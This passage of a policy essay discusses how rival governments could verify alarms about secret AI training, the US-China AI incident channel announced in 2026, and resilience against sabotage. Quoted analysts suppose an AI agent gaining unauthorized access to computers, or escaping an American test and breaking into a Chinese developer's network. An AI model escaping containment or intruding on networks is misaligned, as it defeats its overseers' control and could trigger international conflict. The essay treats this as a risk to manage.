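A government that doubts an alarm could privately ask its rival about it. Suppose an innocent rival could give a convincing answer 70% of the time, and a guilty one 10% of the time. The government would then dismiss about 70 of the 135 alarms in the earlier example, leaving 65. About 56% of the remaining alarms would be true, up from 30%.

The drawback is that the government would wrongly dismiss four of the 40 real breakthroughs and alert all 40 rivals responsible for them. A question can also expose the intelligence source behind it, as the United States feared when Russia asked for more evidence about the 9M729. Asking about something several sources could have revealed, such as a data center's unusual electricity use, would be safer than quoting an internal message.

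A convincing answer might require the rival to show records it would rather keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine code and commands on site and report only whether the developer was complying. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the system.

### The US-China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, the White House announced the closest thing to such a channel between Washington and Beijing, along with a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two governments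 to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

It would probably be used for accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it might be triggered, for example, if an AI agent gained unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

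An AI agent that escapes from an American test and breaks into a Chinese developer's network could look exactly like an American spy. An early warning from Washington might prevent China from treating the intrusion as preparation for sabotage. But a government whose hackers had been caught could falsely claim that an AI agent had escaped, so the warning would be most believable if it arrived before China found the intruder and included enough technical detail for China to check it.

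The announced channel does not clearly cover questions about suspected secret training runs or intruders that neither side admits to. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, on November 17, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides were due to continue the talks at a summit in Shenzhen the next day. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

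### Making sabotage matter less

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to make the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, to discourage conflict without slowing American progress.

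Some kinds of resilience would not make verification harder. If a developer keeps protected copies of a half-trained model at a separate site, a foreign service can still see that a large training run is under way, but sabotage would set the developer back days instead of months. The developer would then have time to investigate an intruder before deciding how to respond. The foreign government would lose some of its ability to stop a dangerous project quietly, which supporters of MAIM would consider a serious loss.
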